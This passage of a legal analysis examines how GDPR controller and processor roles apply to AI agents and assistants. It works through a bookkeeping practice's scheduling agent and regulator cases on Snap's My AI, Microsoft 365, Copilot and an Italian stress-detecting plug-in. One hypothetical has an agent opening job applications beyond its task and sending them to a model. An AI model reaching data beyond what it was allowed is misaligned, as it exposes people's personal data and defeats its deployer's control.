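The AEPD accepts that providers influence what agents do. It also names the developers, the team that deploys and configures the agent, and the user who sets its goals and tools as influences. But it treats the agent's level of autonomy as a design decision by the controller, so a deployer that lets the agent select data at run time has still made a decision about those data. The practice made that decision when it chose the agent, connected the mailbox and let the agent write to clients without asking.

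Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarizes the AEPD's position as being that the processing remains attributable to whoever deploys the agent and determines its purposes and "essential means". The AEPD's own chapter on roles refers only to purposes and means, not "essential means". It does not explain why an agent that selects emails at run time is not choosing essential means, although the autonomy argument depends on that point.

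"Which data" can mean the range of data that a company may use or the particular records it opens. The controller has to decide the range, but a processor's staff often choose particular records. An outside IT technician decides which files to look at while tracing a fault, and his employer is still a processor. If the practice lets the agent search only the emails exchanged with Thursday's clients since the summer, the practice has decided the range, and the agent's choice among those emails is a detail. If the practice connects every mailbox in the office and leaves the rest to the agent, the range is everything, and it becomes much harder to dismiss the argument that the agent's autonomy makes its provider a controller.

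### When nobody foresaw the step

A travel agency's staff know to ignore a medical letter in the employee's inbox, and can explain afterwards what they read and why. Agents are less reliable at both. The AEPD acknowledges that a small change, such as a delay in another service's response, can make an agent take different steps, so testing it beforehand gives limited assurance. It also describes how errors build up. An agent that sends a badly worded query to a database may get incomplete data, treat them as complete, draw a false conclusion and then act on it.

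The AEPD attributes this unpredictability to poor control of the particular system, not to agents as such, so a controller cannot use it as an excuse. This is reasonable for a bank that builds its own agent but demanding for twelve accountants who bought one. They can limit what the agent has access to but cannot redesign how it plans.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call treating an agent as the controller's instrument the simplest analysis and the least adequate, because it settles who is liable but not whether anybody authorised the agent's action. Authorisation matters under the GDPR because a processor that goes beyond its instructions to pursue its own purposes becomes a controller.

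Suppose that, while looking for a free hour on Tuesday, the agent opens a folder of job applications and sends several of them to the model. Neither the practice nor anyone at the provider chose this. Who is responsible probably depends on why the agent could do it. If the practice gave the agent the whole mailbox, knowing that it searches wherever it may find something useful, the step was within the practice's instructions, and the practice is responsible for granting too much access. If the practice had blocked the folder and the agent got in through a software fault, the provider has failed as a processor. The fault alone would probably not make the provider a controller, because the provider was not pursuing a purpose of its own. If the provider built the agent to read widely because it wants detailed profiles of its users for future products, it is pursuing its own purpose and is a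 controller for that reading.

The records of what the agent opened look the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the practice needs to know what it permitted, how the provider described the agent, and what the provider does with the data afterwards.

### Six situations involving outside companies

An agent that runs entirely on the controller's own computers raises no further questions about roles, according to the AEPD. Most agents use outside services, and the guide goes through six situations:

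1. The agent fetches information that is not personal, such as opening hours or share prices. The outside service has no role, provided that it cannot link the request to a particular user through an identifier, a cookie or a search history.
2. The agent sends out information that is not personal for the service to work on, for example a text to translate. The service again has no role if it does not link the text to a user. If it does so in order to provide the service, for instance to remember the user's earlier requests, it is a processor.
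3. The agent sends out personal data for the service to work on as part of the controller's task. The service is a processor.
4. The agent fetches personal data from another organisation, such as a public register. Each organisation is a controller for its own processing. The same is true if the agent collects an employee's billing details from a car rental company that the employer uses.
5. The agent passes personal data to another organisation. The roles are whatever they would be without an agent. If a clinic's agent sends an insurer the details of treatment that the insurer covers, both are controllers.
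6. The organisation buys the whole agent as a service. The provider is a processor to the extent that it handles personal data of users or customers for the organisation's original purpose.

The answers for non-personal information depend on details that a user is unlikely to see. Suppose the agent looks up the travel time from the dialysis clinic to the practice without sending a name. If the request comes from a shared server, the map service may be unable to connect it with anyone. But if the agent is logged in to the bookkeeper's account with the map service, the request goes into her search history and the service has personal data about her. Anyone who can connect the request with Thursday's appointments may also learn something about the owner of the bakery.

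An agent can send the same client letter to a translation service and to an insurer. Only the translation service is a processor, because it works on the letter to produce a translation for the practice. The insurer has its own contract to perform and its own reasons for keeping the letter.

These roles cover only the work the controller wanted. The AEPD notes that an outside service may also use the data to retrain its models or for security, or may ask the people concerned to consent to something else. Such uses can be lawful, but the service must then justify its own role. The controller should not let an agent give consent automatically without some check.

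The whole analysis also assumes that the controller knows which services the agent will call. If the agent can pick any translation site on the internet, the practice cannot sign a data processing agreement with the site first. It also cannot keep the name and address of every processor and sub-processor readily available, as the EDPB expects. The AEPD's list of measures includes a catalogue of approved services. Without one, the practice could hardly comply with the rules on processors for calls that carry personal data.

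### The UK report and its critics' concerns

In January 2026, the UK's ICO published a report on agentic AI that the regulator describes as early thoughts. The report is not guidance and does not set out "formal regulatory expectations", according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. Among the new risks, the ICO lists the difficulty of determining who is a controller or processor along the supply chain.

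The report's main chapter, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, starts from much the same position as the Spanish guide. Agents are not legal entities, and organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. But the ICO more readily acknowledges that, as agents become more autonomous, neither developers nor deployers fully control their behaviour. They can still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept.

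The ICO also expects suppliers to put good controls in place before they sell an agent and to make sure that it suits the customer's tasks, because members of the public are unlikely to know how to set rules for an agent or correct it when it works faster than they can follow. These expectations do not make a supplier a controller. But the ICO said in 2024 that the developer of a closed model and its customer may often be joint controllers. If it takes the same approach to agents, it could find joint control more easily than the AEPD would.

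The ICO warns organisations against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do, and against giving an agent access to information just because it may be useful one day. Many of the people it consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose, perhaps adding more once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start because an agent with more context gives better results. That may well be true, but wider access also means that the user has decided less about the data.

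Reed and colleagues accept that an organisation is liable for an agent that can decide the purposes and means of processing. They argue that deploying such an agent is itself a decision about purposes and means, so the organisation cannot blame the agent. Their objection, the main one in the scholarship, is that regulation assumes the responsible organisation both knows the risks and can control them. With agents, that knowledge is spread along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model for accountants knows something about accounting but little about the particular practice using it. The practice knows its clients but not the weaknesses that the other two have found.

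This knowledge may never reach the practice. Suppliers may keep it confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk arises only when several companies' products work together. Reed and colleagues conclude that the user ends up liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They would keep the user primarily responsible but also involve suppliers, either directly through new duties or indirectly through guidance on what information users should demand from them. Microsoft funded the research, though closer regulation of suppliers would hardly benefit the company.

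Reed and colleagues also doubt that an organisation can comply just by reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards. It has to use technical controls to restrict what the agent can do. They point out a perverse incentive, because an organisation that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of its own failures, while one that barely monitors its agent can plausibly say it did not know about them.

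This criticism is more persuasive as a case for changing the law than as an account of the law today. Knowing more than its customer does not make a provider a controller. Processors have always known more about their own systems, which is why Article 28 requires them to give the controller the information needed to show compliance. For an agent, that information has to include records of what the agent did. Thirty experts met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the future risks of agents. Their report, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), notes that legal roles do not map cleanly onto an agent's work from start to finish. A human supervisor may see only the final result, while another company holds the logs of the earlier steps.

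If the software maker will not share those logs, the practice cannot find out whether the agent opened the job applications. But Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which records detailed enough to trace an agent's mistakes can amount to surveillance of the people who use it or appear in its data. The practice may need to know that the agent opened the email about dialysis without needing another copy of the email in the log.

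### Moving Thursday's meetings

The practice's own agent illustrates these roles. The software maker supplies it as an online service, runs it on its own servers and pays a model provider for the model. An office services company provides the practice's email and calendar under a separate contract. For some meetings, the agent rents a room through a booking site that collects the visitor's name. The clients are the bakery, which is a limited company, and a retired teacher who gets help with her tax return. Nobody uses the data for anything except moving the meetings.

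| Step | Practice | Software maker | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper asks the agent to move the meetings | Controller | Processor | None involved |
| The agent reads the calendar | Controller | Processor | Office services company: processor |
| The agent searches the mail for times that suit each client | Controller | Processor | Office services company: processor |
| The agent sends extracts to the model, which proposes new times | Controller | Processor | Model provider: sub-processor |
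| The agent writes to the clients | Controller | Processor | Office services company: processor. Bakery: controller for its own use of the message. Teacher: no role |
| The agent looks for a free room without naming anyone | Controller | Processor | Booking site: no role, if it cannot link the search to a person |
| The agent books the room in the teacher's name | Controller | Processor | Booking site: controller for the booking |
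| The agent remembers which times suit each client | Controller | Processor | None involved |

The practice is the controller throughout, even when the agent searches for a room without naming anyone, because the maker's servers still link that search to the bookkeeper's account.

The office services company and the software maker are both processors for the practice, and neither works for the other. Because the practice hired the office services company before it had an agent, the maker does not have to treat that company as its sub-processor, but the practice must permit the two to exchange data. In many email services, an administrator does this by approving the agent's request for access. This is one of the few times the practice decides which data the agent can access, so it matters whether the request covers one calendar or everybody's mail.

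The booking site has no role when the agent looks for a room, but becomes a controller when it receives the teacher's name because, like the taxi firm that needs its passengers' names, it sells a service of its own. A scheduling service that the practice subscribes to would be a processor if it offered clients available times on the practice's behalf and did nothing else with their names. If the maker had hired that service as part of the agent, it would be a sub-processor.

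A mistake by the agent does not change the roles. If the agent tells the teacher that the bakery's meeting has to move because of a tax inspection, the practice is still the controller for that unlawful disclosure. The practice may have a claim against the maker if the maker ignored the practice's instructions or failed in its own duties.

### An employee's personal agent

Now suppose the practice has no agent, but the bookkeeper pays for one herself. She uses it at home to manage her appointments, then connects it to her work mailbox. The provider has a contract with her and has never heard of the practice.

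Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply when an individual processes personal data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives private correspondence and address lists as examples. The retired teacher therefore has no role in the table, and she can keep the practice's email, forward it to her daughter or print it out without needing a legal basis.

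The household exemption covers only individuals, and Recital 18 limits it to activities with no connection to a profession or business. The CJEU also interprets it strictly. In a 2014 case, a Czech man had put up a camera after repeated attacks on his home, and it recorded his front door and part of the public footpath. The court held that because the camera recorded a public space, this was not a purely personal or household activity, even though he only wanted to protect his family.

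If the bookkeeper uses her agent to move clients' meetings, the exemption does not apply, because she is doing her job. The practice is probably the controller, even if nobody there approved the agent, because its employees normally act as part of it. Client data then go to a company with which the practice has no data processing agreement. The practice might not find out until a client asks about messages from an unfamiliar assistant.

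Her purpose may also be private, such as keeping her dentist appointments clear of work meetings. The agent still reads clients' names and possibly their messages, so it is hard to call this purely personal. The EDPB accepts that an employee who unlawfully uses her employer's data for her own purposes can become a controller herself. The GDPR has no lighter role for her, though this one seems harsh. The practice could still be at fault if it did nothing to prevent the connection, and it may have to treat the disclosure as a data breach.

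The provider's role is uncertain because the provider cannot easily tell that the mailbox belongs to an employer. If it decides how long to keep the messages, or uses them to improve its product, it is a controller for that processing. If it only carries out the bookkeeper's requests about her work, it might be a processor for a practice it has never dealt with. Providers could avoid some of this confusion by asking users who owns an account before connecting to it. The practice can also set its email service to block any app that an administrator has not approved.

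Employees can also build agents themselves. The AEPD calls this "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic", and warns that people are tempted to set up agents outside their organisation's rules because the tools are simple. The ICO is concerned about agents that staff create for a single task and then delete, since the person who oversees data protection may never learn that they existed. If a trainee at the practice builds an agent that sorts clients' receipts, the practice is the controller for whatever the agent does with them. Letting trainees test agents on invented receipts gives them less reason to use real ones in secret, though banning all such experiments would be simpler.

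If the bookkeeper connects the agent only to her private mailbox and uses it to organise a family party, the household exemption probably covers her. It does not cover the provider, because Recital 18 says that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The recital does not say whether such a company is a controller or a processor, and the AEPD's February guide does not address domestic use. If the provider were only a processor, its controller would be a person to whom the GDPR does not apply, and nobody would need a legal basis for reading the guests' messages or have to tell them about the agent. This is a good reason to examine closely whether the provider itself makes the essential decisions, such as what the agent remembers and for how long. The guests have no say in these decisions, and the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI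 agents* (2026) notes that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent exists.

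## What regulators have done about assistant features

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private messages. The companies had intended to collect the messages through AI agents and similar tools that users connect to their email and messaging accounts. The DPC is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, so a commitment made to it can change a product across the EU.

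### Private messages and AI training in Ireland

The DPC spent some weeks in talks with the companies. It told them that training on private communications seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. The companies committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about the sensitive data that Article 9 protects. The DPC is still discussing this and other issues with them and says it will take further regulatory action where necessary.

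The DPC did not say which article of the GDPR such training would breach. The most likely obstacle is that the company would need a legal basis for everyone whose data is in the mailbox, including people who have never dealt with the company.

In its announcement, the DPC named no companies or products and did not publish the commitments, so outsiders cannot tell how long they last or what exceptions they contain. It is unclear whether "private communications" include business email. The DPC refers to email and direct messaging services in general, and its concern about people who do not know that an agent is reading their messages applies equally to a client who writes to the accounting practice. But the practice might connect its mailbox under a business contract with different terms on training, and the DPC did not address that case.

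The DPC's statement covered only training. It did not say who is the controller when an agent reads a mailbox to do what its user asked, such as finding a free hour on Tuesday. A company could keep its promise fully and still not have settled whether it is a controller or a processor for that task.

The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged them to read the companies' policies. That advice must concern training on data other than private messages, since the DPC considers training on private messages unlawful whether or not anyone opts out. It is little help to someone who writes to an agent's user but has no account with the company.

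The talks are part of a larger programme, which the DPC described in September in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Between 2021 and 2025, its supervision staff engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services. Companies take part voluntarily, and the work is separate from formal inquiries. The DPC aims to influence a product's design before its European launch. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the products included language models, facial recognition and agents, according to the DPC's announcement (2026). Most of these engagements ended with recommendations, though the DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company does not address the risks.

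Before the DPC published its findings, Linkomies wrote in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI products for 79% of that quarter. The most common complaint was about transparency. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that it came up in 72% of the supervision staff's decisions. Some companies had reasons for saying little, such as the risk that criminals who know how a fraud detector works may be able to avoid it. The DPC answered that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. It also told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people do not use.

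An agent's provider would find that last requirement hard to meet. A notice inside the agent's app reaches the user, but most of the people whose messages the agent reads will never open the app. According to Woollacott, the DPC expects more cases involving agents. The DPC announced the commitments on private messages ten weeks after publishing the report.

This kind of supervision can stop a use of data before it starts, while a formal inquiry might take years to reach the same result. But nobody outside the talks learns the reasoning. A binding order would have had to be addressed to a controller or a processor, so the DPC would have had to decide which one the company was. A voluntary promise lets both sides avoid that question.

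### Snap's My AI in the UK

The UK's ICO has published far more about My AI, the Snapchat chatbot later at issue in the Cologne ruling. Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. By May, Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

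The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes what happened to each question. Snap sent it to OpenAI, whose model wrote the answer, together with:

- a number of the user's earlier questions
- whether the user's profile gave an age between 13 and 17
- the user's city, if the user had let Snapchat see their location
- Snap's own instructions on how My AI should respond.

Snap checked the answer against a list of terms before showing it, and replaced it with an error message if it contained one. It also kept summaries of past conversations so that My AI could remember facts about the user. If Snap's software detected that the user might want to buy something, Snap sent the question, the user's age group and a unique ID to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement to go with the answer. Apart from the advertising, My AI's technical design was a relay like the one in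 the bookkeeping example.

The ICO investigated whether Snap had carried out a proper impact assessment before launching My AI, as Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires for high-risk processing. In a preliminary notice on 6 October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap's assessment was inadequate. Among other things, Snap had not properly considered how generative AI changed the data it handled, the use of advertising aimed at teenagers, or the large amount of sensitive data people might type in. It had also removed a warning in the app against sharing confidential information without explaining why. The ICO proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced a proper assessment.

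Teenagers were a particular concern. In the weeks when only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. In April 2023, after the general release, they made up about 13% of its monthly users.

Snap's first four assessments recorded that a high risk to teenagers remained even after its safeguards. Under Article 36, a controller that reaches that conclusion must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. Snap said its staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium but had written down the wrong level by mistake, then copied it into each new version without noticing. The ICO remarked that such an important error had remained through four rounds of a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation, which a senior executive had supported with a signed statement.

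On 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, Snap submitted a fifth and much more detailed assessment. The ICO decided on 21 May 2024 that this version complied with the law, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It closed the case and, in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing generative AI products to market. The ICO said it had not examined the rest of Snap's processing for My AI, so the decision does not approve the advertising or the memories.

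The ICO did decide one question about roles, concluding that the American parent, Snap Inc., was the sole controller. At first it thought that the London subsidiary, Snap Group Limited, was also a controller, having noticed in the subsidiary's annual report that it earned its money mainly from advertising. Snap replied that Snap Inc. alone decided what My AI did with data, that outside companies supplied the advertisements, and that the subsidiary only resold Snapchat to people in the UK. Snap also listed the executives and teams that had decided to launch the chatbot, all of them at Snap Inc.

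The Cologne court reached a different result in September 2026, holding the London company at least jointly responsible for German users' data. The court looked at the rights the company had reserved in its terms of service, while the ICO looked at who made decisions inside the group.

The ICO's approach is closer to the usual test, which depends on who actually decides why and how personal data is processed. But much of its evidence was Snap's account, and Snap wrote the fifth assessment while under investigation by the ICO. The court used a document the company had written for its customers before its role was in dispute. A software maker that expects to be treated as a reseller should check that its terms of service describe it as one.

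In its reasoning about who controlled the data, the ICO considered only the two Snap companies. Elsewhere in the decision, the ICO calls Microsoft an "advertising processor" and refers to "Snap and its processors" when describing how My AI uses OpenAI's model. That suggests OpenAI was a processor, but a passing description is weak evidence about other model providers, and it does not show how the ICO would classify one that keeps prompts for its own use.

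### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

Two other cases concern Microsoft 365 but not an AI assistant. They are relevant because both regulators examined what a vendor may do with its customers' data for its own purposes, and Copilot now runs inside Microsoft 365 on much of the same data.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021, before Copilot existed. It applied Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions. In its decision of 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had broken the purpose limitation rule continuously since the investigation began. The Commission's contract with Microsoft did not sufficiently specify which types of personal data Microsoft would collect and for which purposes (Kroet, 2024). The Commission had also broken rules on sending data outside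 the EU and on unauthorised disclosure. The EDPS gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply.

The EDPS addressed its orders to the customer, because it supervises EU institutions and not their suppliers. But its finding also affects the supplier's role. If a contract does not specify what data the supplier may collect and why, the customer's instructions have no clear limit, and nobody can tell whether the supplier is processing data for the customer or for itself. A new AI feature makes this worse, because it can add new data, such as prompts, and new reasons for keeping it.

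Both the European Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. Meanwhile, the Commission changed its contract. It sent the EDPS a report in December 2024 and further documents in July 2025, and Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, closed the case on 11 July. In his letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (2025), he concluded that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" in its use of the suite.

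The European Commission had made several changes to reach that point. It specified the types of data and the purposes, and gave binding documented instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors. It arranged for stricter data protection terms to cover every Microsoft 365 service it receives. The new contract lists the countries outside the EU to which data may be sent, and the Commission had determined who may receive it there. Microsoft had also finished setting up its EU Data Boundary and was moving more of its staff and data centres into the EU.

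According to Wiewiórowski, the European Commission took measures to keep the data and purposes sufficiently specified even if Microsoft changes how its services operate. This is especially relevant to AI features, because a supplier can suddenly add an assistant to software a customer already uses. Wiewiórowski did not describe the measures in detail, but the principle would suit any customer. The contract should fix what the supplier may do, so that an update cannot extend it.

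The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) notes that the closed proceedings covered only certain provisions and that the EDPS had not confirmed the European Commission's compliance with the others. The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same contract, but an accounting practice cannot buy under it. Even the Commission, which has a legal service and its own data protection officer, needed sixteen months after the decision to get acceptable terms.

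### Microsoft 365 Education in Austria

An Austrian family spent months trying to find out what Microsoft 365 Education, the school version of the office suite, had recorded about their daughter. When her father asked for a copy of her data, Microsoft referred him to the school, which could tell him very little. The school, the education ministry and Microsoft could not explain what data the product collected, why, or who else received it, according to CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students*. In June 2024, the privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint on the girl's behalf against all three and the regional Education Directorate.

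The Austrian data protection authority (DSB) decided the complaint on 8 October 2025. It found that Microsoft had failed to give the girl full access to her data and ordered the company to do so. *Microsoft's education software broke EU privacy rules, Austrian regulator finds* (Tar, 2025) reported that the school and the ministry had also broken the law and had to provide fuller information. All three had ten weeks to delete any cookie data in her account that was not technically necessary. The DSB dismissed the complaint against the Education Directorate because it did not consider the directorate a controller, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Austrian data protection authority issued its ruling following investigation into Microsoft*.

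Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product. The ministry's framework agreement was with that subsidiary, but the DSB rejected the argument. It found that Microsoft Corporation in the United States had made the key decisions and treated the parent as the main controller, according to Digital Watch's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR*. In the Snap case, the ICO also looked at who had made the decisions and identified the American parent.

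More important for AI features, the DSB ordered Microsoft to clarify phrases it had used to describe some of its uses of data, such as "internal reporting", "business modelling" and "improvement of core functionality", Notebookcheck reported. Microsoft also had to say whether it passed data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr. The order does not mean that OpenAI had received any data, but it shows that a person can demand to know whether an AI company is among the recipients. It also shows that when a vendor itself decided on the use, it cannot send her to its customer for the answer.

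Software makers describe training on customers' prompts in terms close to "improvement of core functionality". A customer cannot tell from such a phrase in its contract whether the maker fixes errors in the customer's own service or uses its data to build products for others. After the Austrian decision, a maker that relies on the phrase should expect a regulator to ask for details.

The DSB issued a second decision on 21 January 2026, about tracking cookies, which are small files that a website stores on a person's device. Microsoft had placed cookies on the girl's device that could analyse her behaviour, collect browser data and support advertising. According to LexisNexis, the DSB found that Microsoft had no legal basis for this and gave it four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. Microsoft said that it was reviewing the decision and that the product met all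 required data protection standards.

CADE Project's *Austrian watchdog orders Microsoft to stop tracking schoolchildren in Microsoft 365 Education* reports that the school and the ministry told the DSB they had not known about the tracking. Their ignorance counts against joint control, since the shop in Fashion ID knew what Facebook's button collected. But the October decision shows that a customer unaware of the tracking can still be at fault for failing to tell people what happens to their data.

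### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

Dutch universities and colleges, which are customers rather than regulators, have examined Copilot itself. SURF, the cooperative that arranges IT services for Dutch education and research, had the consultancy Privacy Company carry out an impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2024, SURF published the assessment, which listed four high risks, and advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. Copilot could include incorrect information about people in its answers, and Microsoft was not clear enough about the data it collected on how people used the assistant.

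SURF then negotiated with Microsoft, which provided more information and made changes. In September 2025, SURF replaced its warning against Copilot with advice to use it cautiously. The updated assessment listed no high risks and two medium ones: incorrect personal data in answers, and how long Microsoft keeps data about Copilot use.

These assessments were done for a buyer, SURF, which cannot fine Microsoft and whose opinion does not settle anyone's legal role. SURF has influence because it represents many customers who might not buy. Unlike the Irish talks, the assessments are public, so a customer with no bargaining power can read which problems a larger one found. The remaining concern about usage data resembles the Austrian case. A supplier that keeps records of how people use its assistant has to explain whether it keeps them for the customer or for itself.

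### A stress detector in Slack and Teams

In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on an AI plug-in that Myndoor, an Italian startup, sells for Slack and Microsoft Teams. The plug-in analyses the messages a user writes, estimates how stressed the user is, and offers suggestions. An employer buys the plug-in, and each employee decides whether to turn it on.

The Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports that many public bodies were using the plug-in. Inspectors visited Myndoor on 3 and 4 June 2025. The company told them that the organisation named in the reports had not bought the plug-in. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) therefore deals with what employers who buy the plug-in might do with their employees' data.

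The Garante held that Myndoor is the controller. The company deals directly and only with the employees who choose to use the service, and the employer has no technical means of seeing their messages or results. The Garante compared the arrangement to health insurance that an employer buys for its staff. The employer does not process the claims and would have no lawful reason to know which treatment an employee had.

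An employer also pays for the bookkeeping assistant, but in that case the practice is the controller and the software maker is its processor. The roles differ because the assistant serves the practice's purpose: the bookkeeper uses it to do the practice's work, and the practice gets the result. A stressed employee uses Myndoor's plug-in for her own benefit, and only she gets the result. If her employer made her use it and looked at her scores, the employer would be pursuing its own purpose, and the analysis would have to change.

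The comparison with insurance works less well for messages, because an insurer does not read the company's correspondence. This plug-in analyses what employees write at work, including what they write about clients and colleagues. If the bookkeeper turned it on and then told a colleague in Teams about the bakery owner's dialysis, Myndoor would receive health data that the practice holds as a controller. The bookkeeper can agree to an analysis of her own mood, but not to that disclosure. An employer that allows such a plug-in in its chat system should consider the disclosure separately, even if it never sees a stress score.

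Myndoor's account of its role was not entirely consistent. It told the Garante in December 2025 that it was the controller regardless of how it sold the service, but in the same letter it used the word "controller" for its customer. It also said that, after a redesign, it no longer acquired personal data, because it used only a unique ID that could not reveal who the user was. The Garante still treated it as a company that collects and processes personal data. There is good reason for that view, since Myndoor told users in its privacy notice that the analysed text might include names, telephone numbers and sensitive data, which replacing the account name with an ID does not remove.

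The Garante's main concern was a report, available to employers on request, that showed the average stress level of all employees who used the plug-in. Myndoor produced the report weekly, but only if at least ten people were using the plug-in. It had supplied the report to one company. When the number of users there fell, the system stopped producing reports and blocked access to the old ones.

Those safeguards reduce the risk that an employer could identify somebody, but Italian law also forbids employers to collect information about their staff that is irrelevant to the job, and the Garante counts an employee's emotional state as such information. Looking after employees' health is the company doctor's task, not the employer's. The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. The Garante concluded that employers must not receive information that an AI system has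 inferred about their staff, and that Myndoor should consider switching off functions that could conflict with these rules.

The case ended in a formal warning under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, which authorities use for planned processing that is likely to break the law. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Garante found no violation on the current facts. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reported that the Garante imposed no fine. The warning shows designers that a controller can create a problem for its customers by offering them a function they may not lawfully use. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 19 May* (2026) notes that the Garante wants Myndoor to prevent even indirect access, starting at the design stage.

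The same digest describes less formal action by Belgium's data protection authority, which investigated a smartphone app for conversations with an AI model and published the points that companies tend to neglect. These included how long companies keep chat histories and how little users know about what happens to those histories. Another was that when several companies supply parts of a product, it is not always obvious which company has which role. The authority also observed that developers sometimes concentrate on the product and growth and attend to their legal duties only later.

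Spain's AEPD alerted the EDPB to a preliminary study of trackers in popular AI assistants by the research institute IMDEA Networks. The researchers reported that permanent links to users' conversations could reach outside companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok, and that trackers could connect the conversations with users' identities. If regulators confirm this, Fashion ID would be the obvious precedent. A company that builds another company's tracker into its assistant could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it on, regardless of its contract with the model provider.

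### Which cases decided a role

Three of these cases contain a decision on who is a controller. The others ended in promises, better paperwork or advice.

| Case | Decision on roles | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and private messages, Ireland | None | Companies promised not to train on private messages | Talks continue |
| Snap's My AI, UK | Snap Inc. is the sole controller, not its London subsidiary | No enforcement notice after a fifth risk assessment | Closed in May 2024 |
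| European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 | The case turned on the European Commission's contract and instructions | Orders to the European Commission, which then complied | Closed in July 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Education, Austria | Microsoft Corporation is the main controller; the Education Directorate is not one | Orders to disclose information and stop unnecessary cookies | Decisions in October 2025 and January 2026 |
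| Copilot in Dutch education | None, as this was a buyer's assessment | Advice to use Copilot cautiously | Last rating described here: September 2025 |
| Myndoor's plug-in, Italy | Myndoor is the controller; the employer does not process the data | Warning without a fine | Closed in May 2026 |

In the British and Austrian cases, much of the argument was about which company within a group was responsible. That matters to anyone who wants to complain or sue, but it does not help a customer work out whether its supplier is a processor. The Italian decision is more relevant to that question, because the Garante had to decide whether the vendor or the organisation that paid for the feature was responsible.

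None of the three decisions deals with a software maker that only passes its customers' prompts to a model provider. The view that such a maker is a processor rests on the GDPR's definitions and on guidance from the EDPB and IMY. Regulators have had more reason to look at companies that use data for their own purposes, such as advertising, tracking or training. A maker that wants to remain a processor can learn most from the European Commission's revised contract with Microsoft.

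## The same feature under privacy laws outside the EU

Suppose the accounting practice discusses the bakery's books with its owner on a video call, and a meeting assistant joins to transcribe and summarize the call. The assistant's maker keeps the recording on its servers and may use it to improve its speech recognition model. Under the GDPR, the maker is a processor for the transcript and a controller for the training. The same is true in the UK, where the law uses the GDPR's roles and the ICO applies them even to AI agents. In California, the maker may be able to train on the recording under one law without changing its role, but under another it may count as an eavesdropper even before any training.

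### California's service-provider rule

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) distinguishes businesses, service providers and third parties. A business is a for-profit company that decides why and how to process the personal information of California residents and meets at least one of three thresholds: it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million; it buys, sells or shares the information of at least 100,000 residents or households; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A service provider processes information for a business under a written contract that limits what the provider may do with it. A third party is, broadly, any other company that receives the information.

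The first two roles roughly match controller and processor. A twelve-person accounting practice would be too small to count as a business, so in this example a large accounting firm buys the meeting assistant.

Under section 7050 of the CCPA regulations, a service provider may use the information it receives internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract does not mention this. It may not use the information to perform services for anyone else. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that sends marketing emails for a business may study how people respond to the emails, improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone. It may not use the business's address list to send emails for another business.

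The maker of the meeting assistant can therefore probably learn from the firm's calls that its model mishears "accrual", correct the model and give every customer the better version, all while remaining a service provider under the CCPA. In the EU, the same work would make it a controller. The results differ because much of the CCPA concerns companies that pass information on to others, and a service provider that learns from data internally passes nothing on. The GDPR applies to every use of personal data, so it matters who decided on each use.

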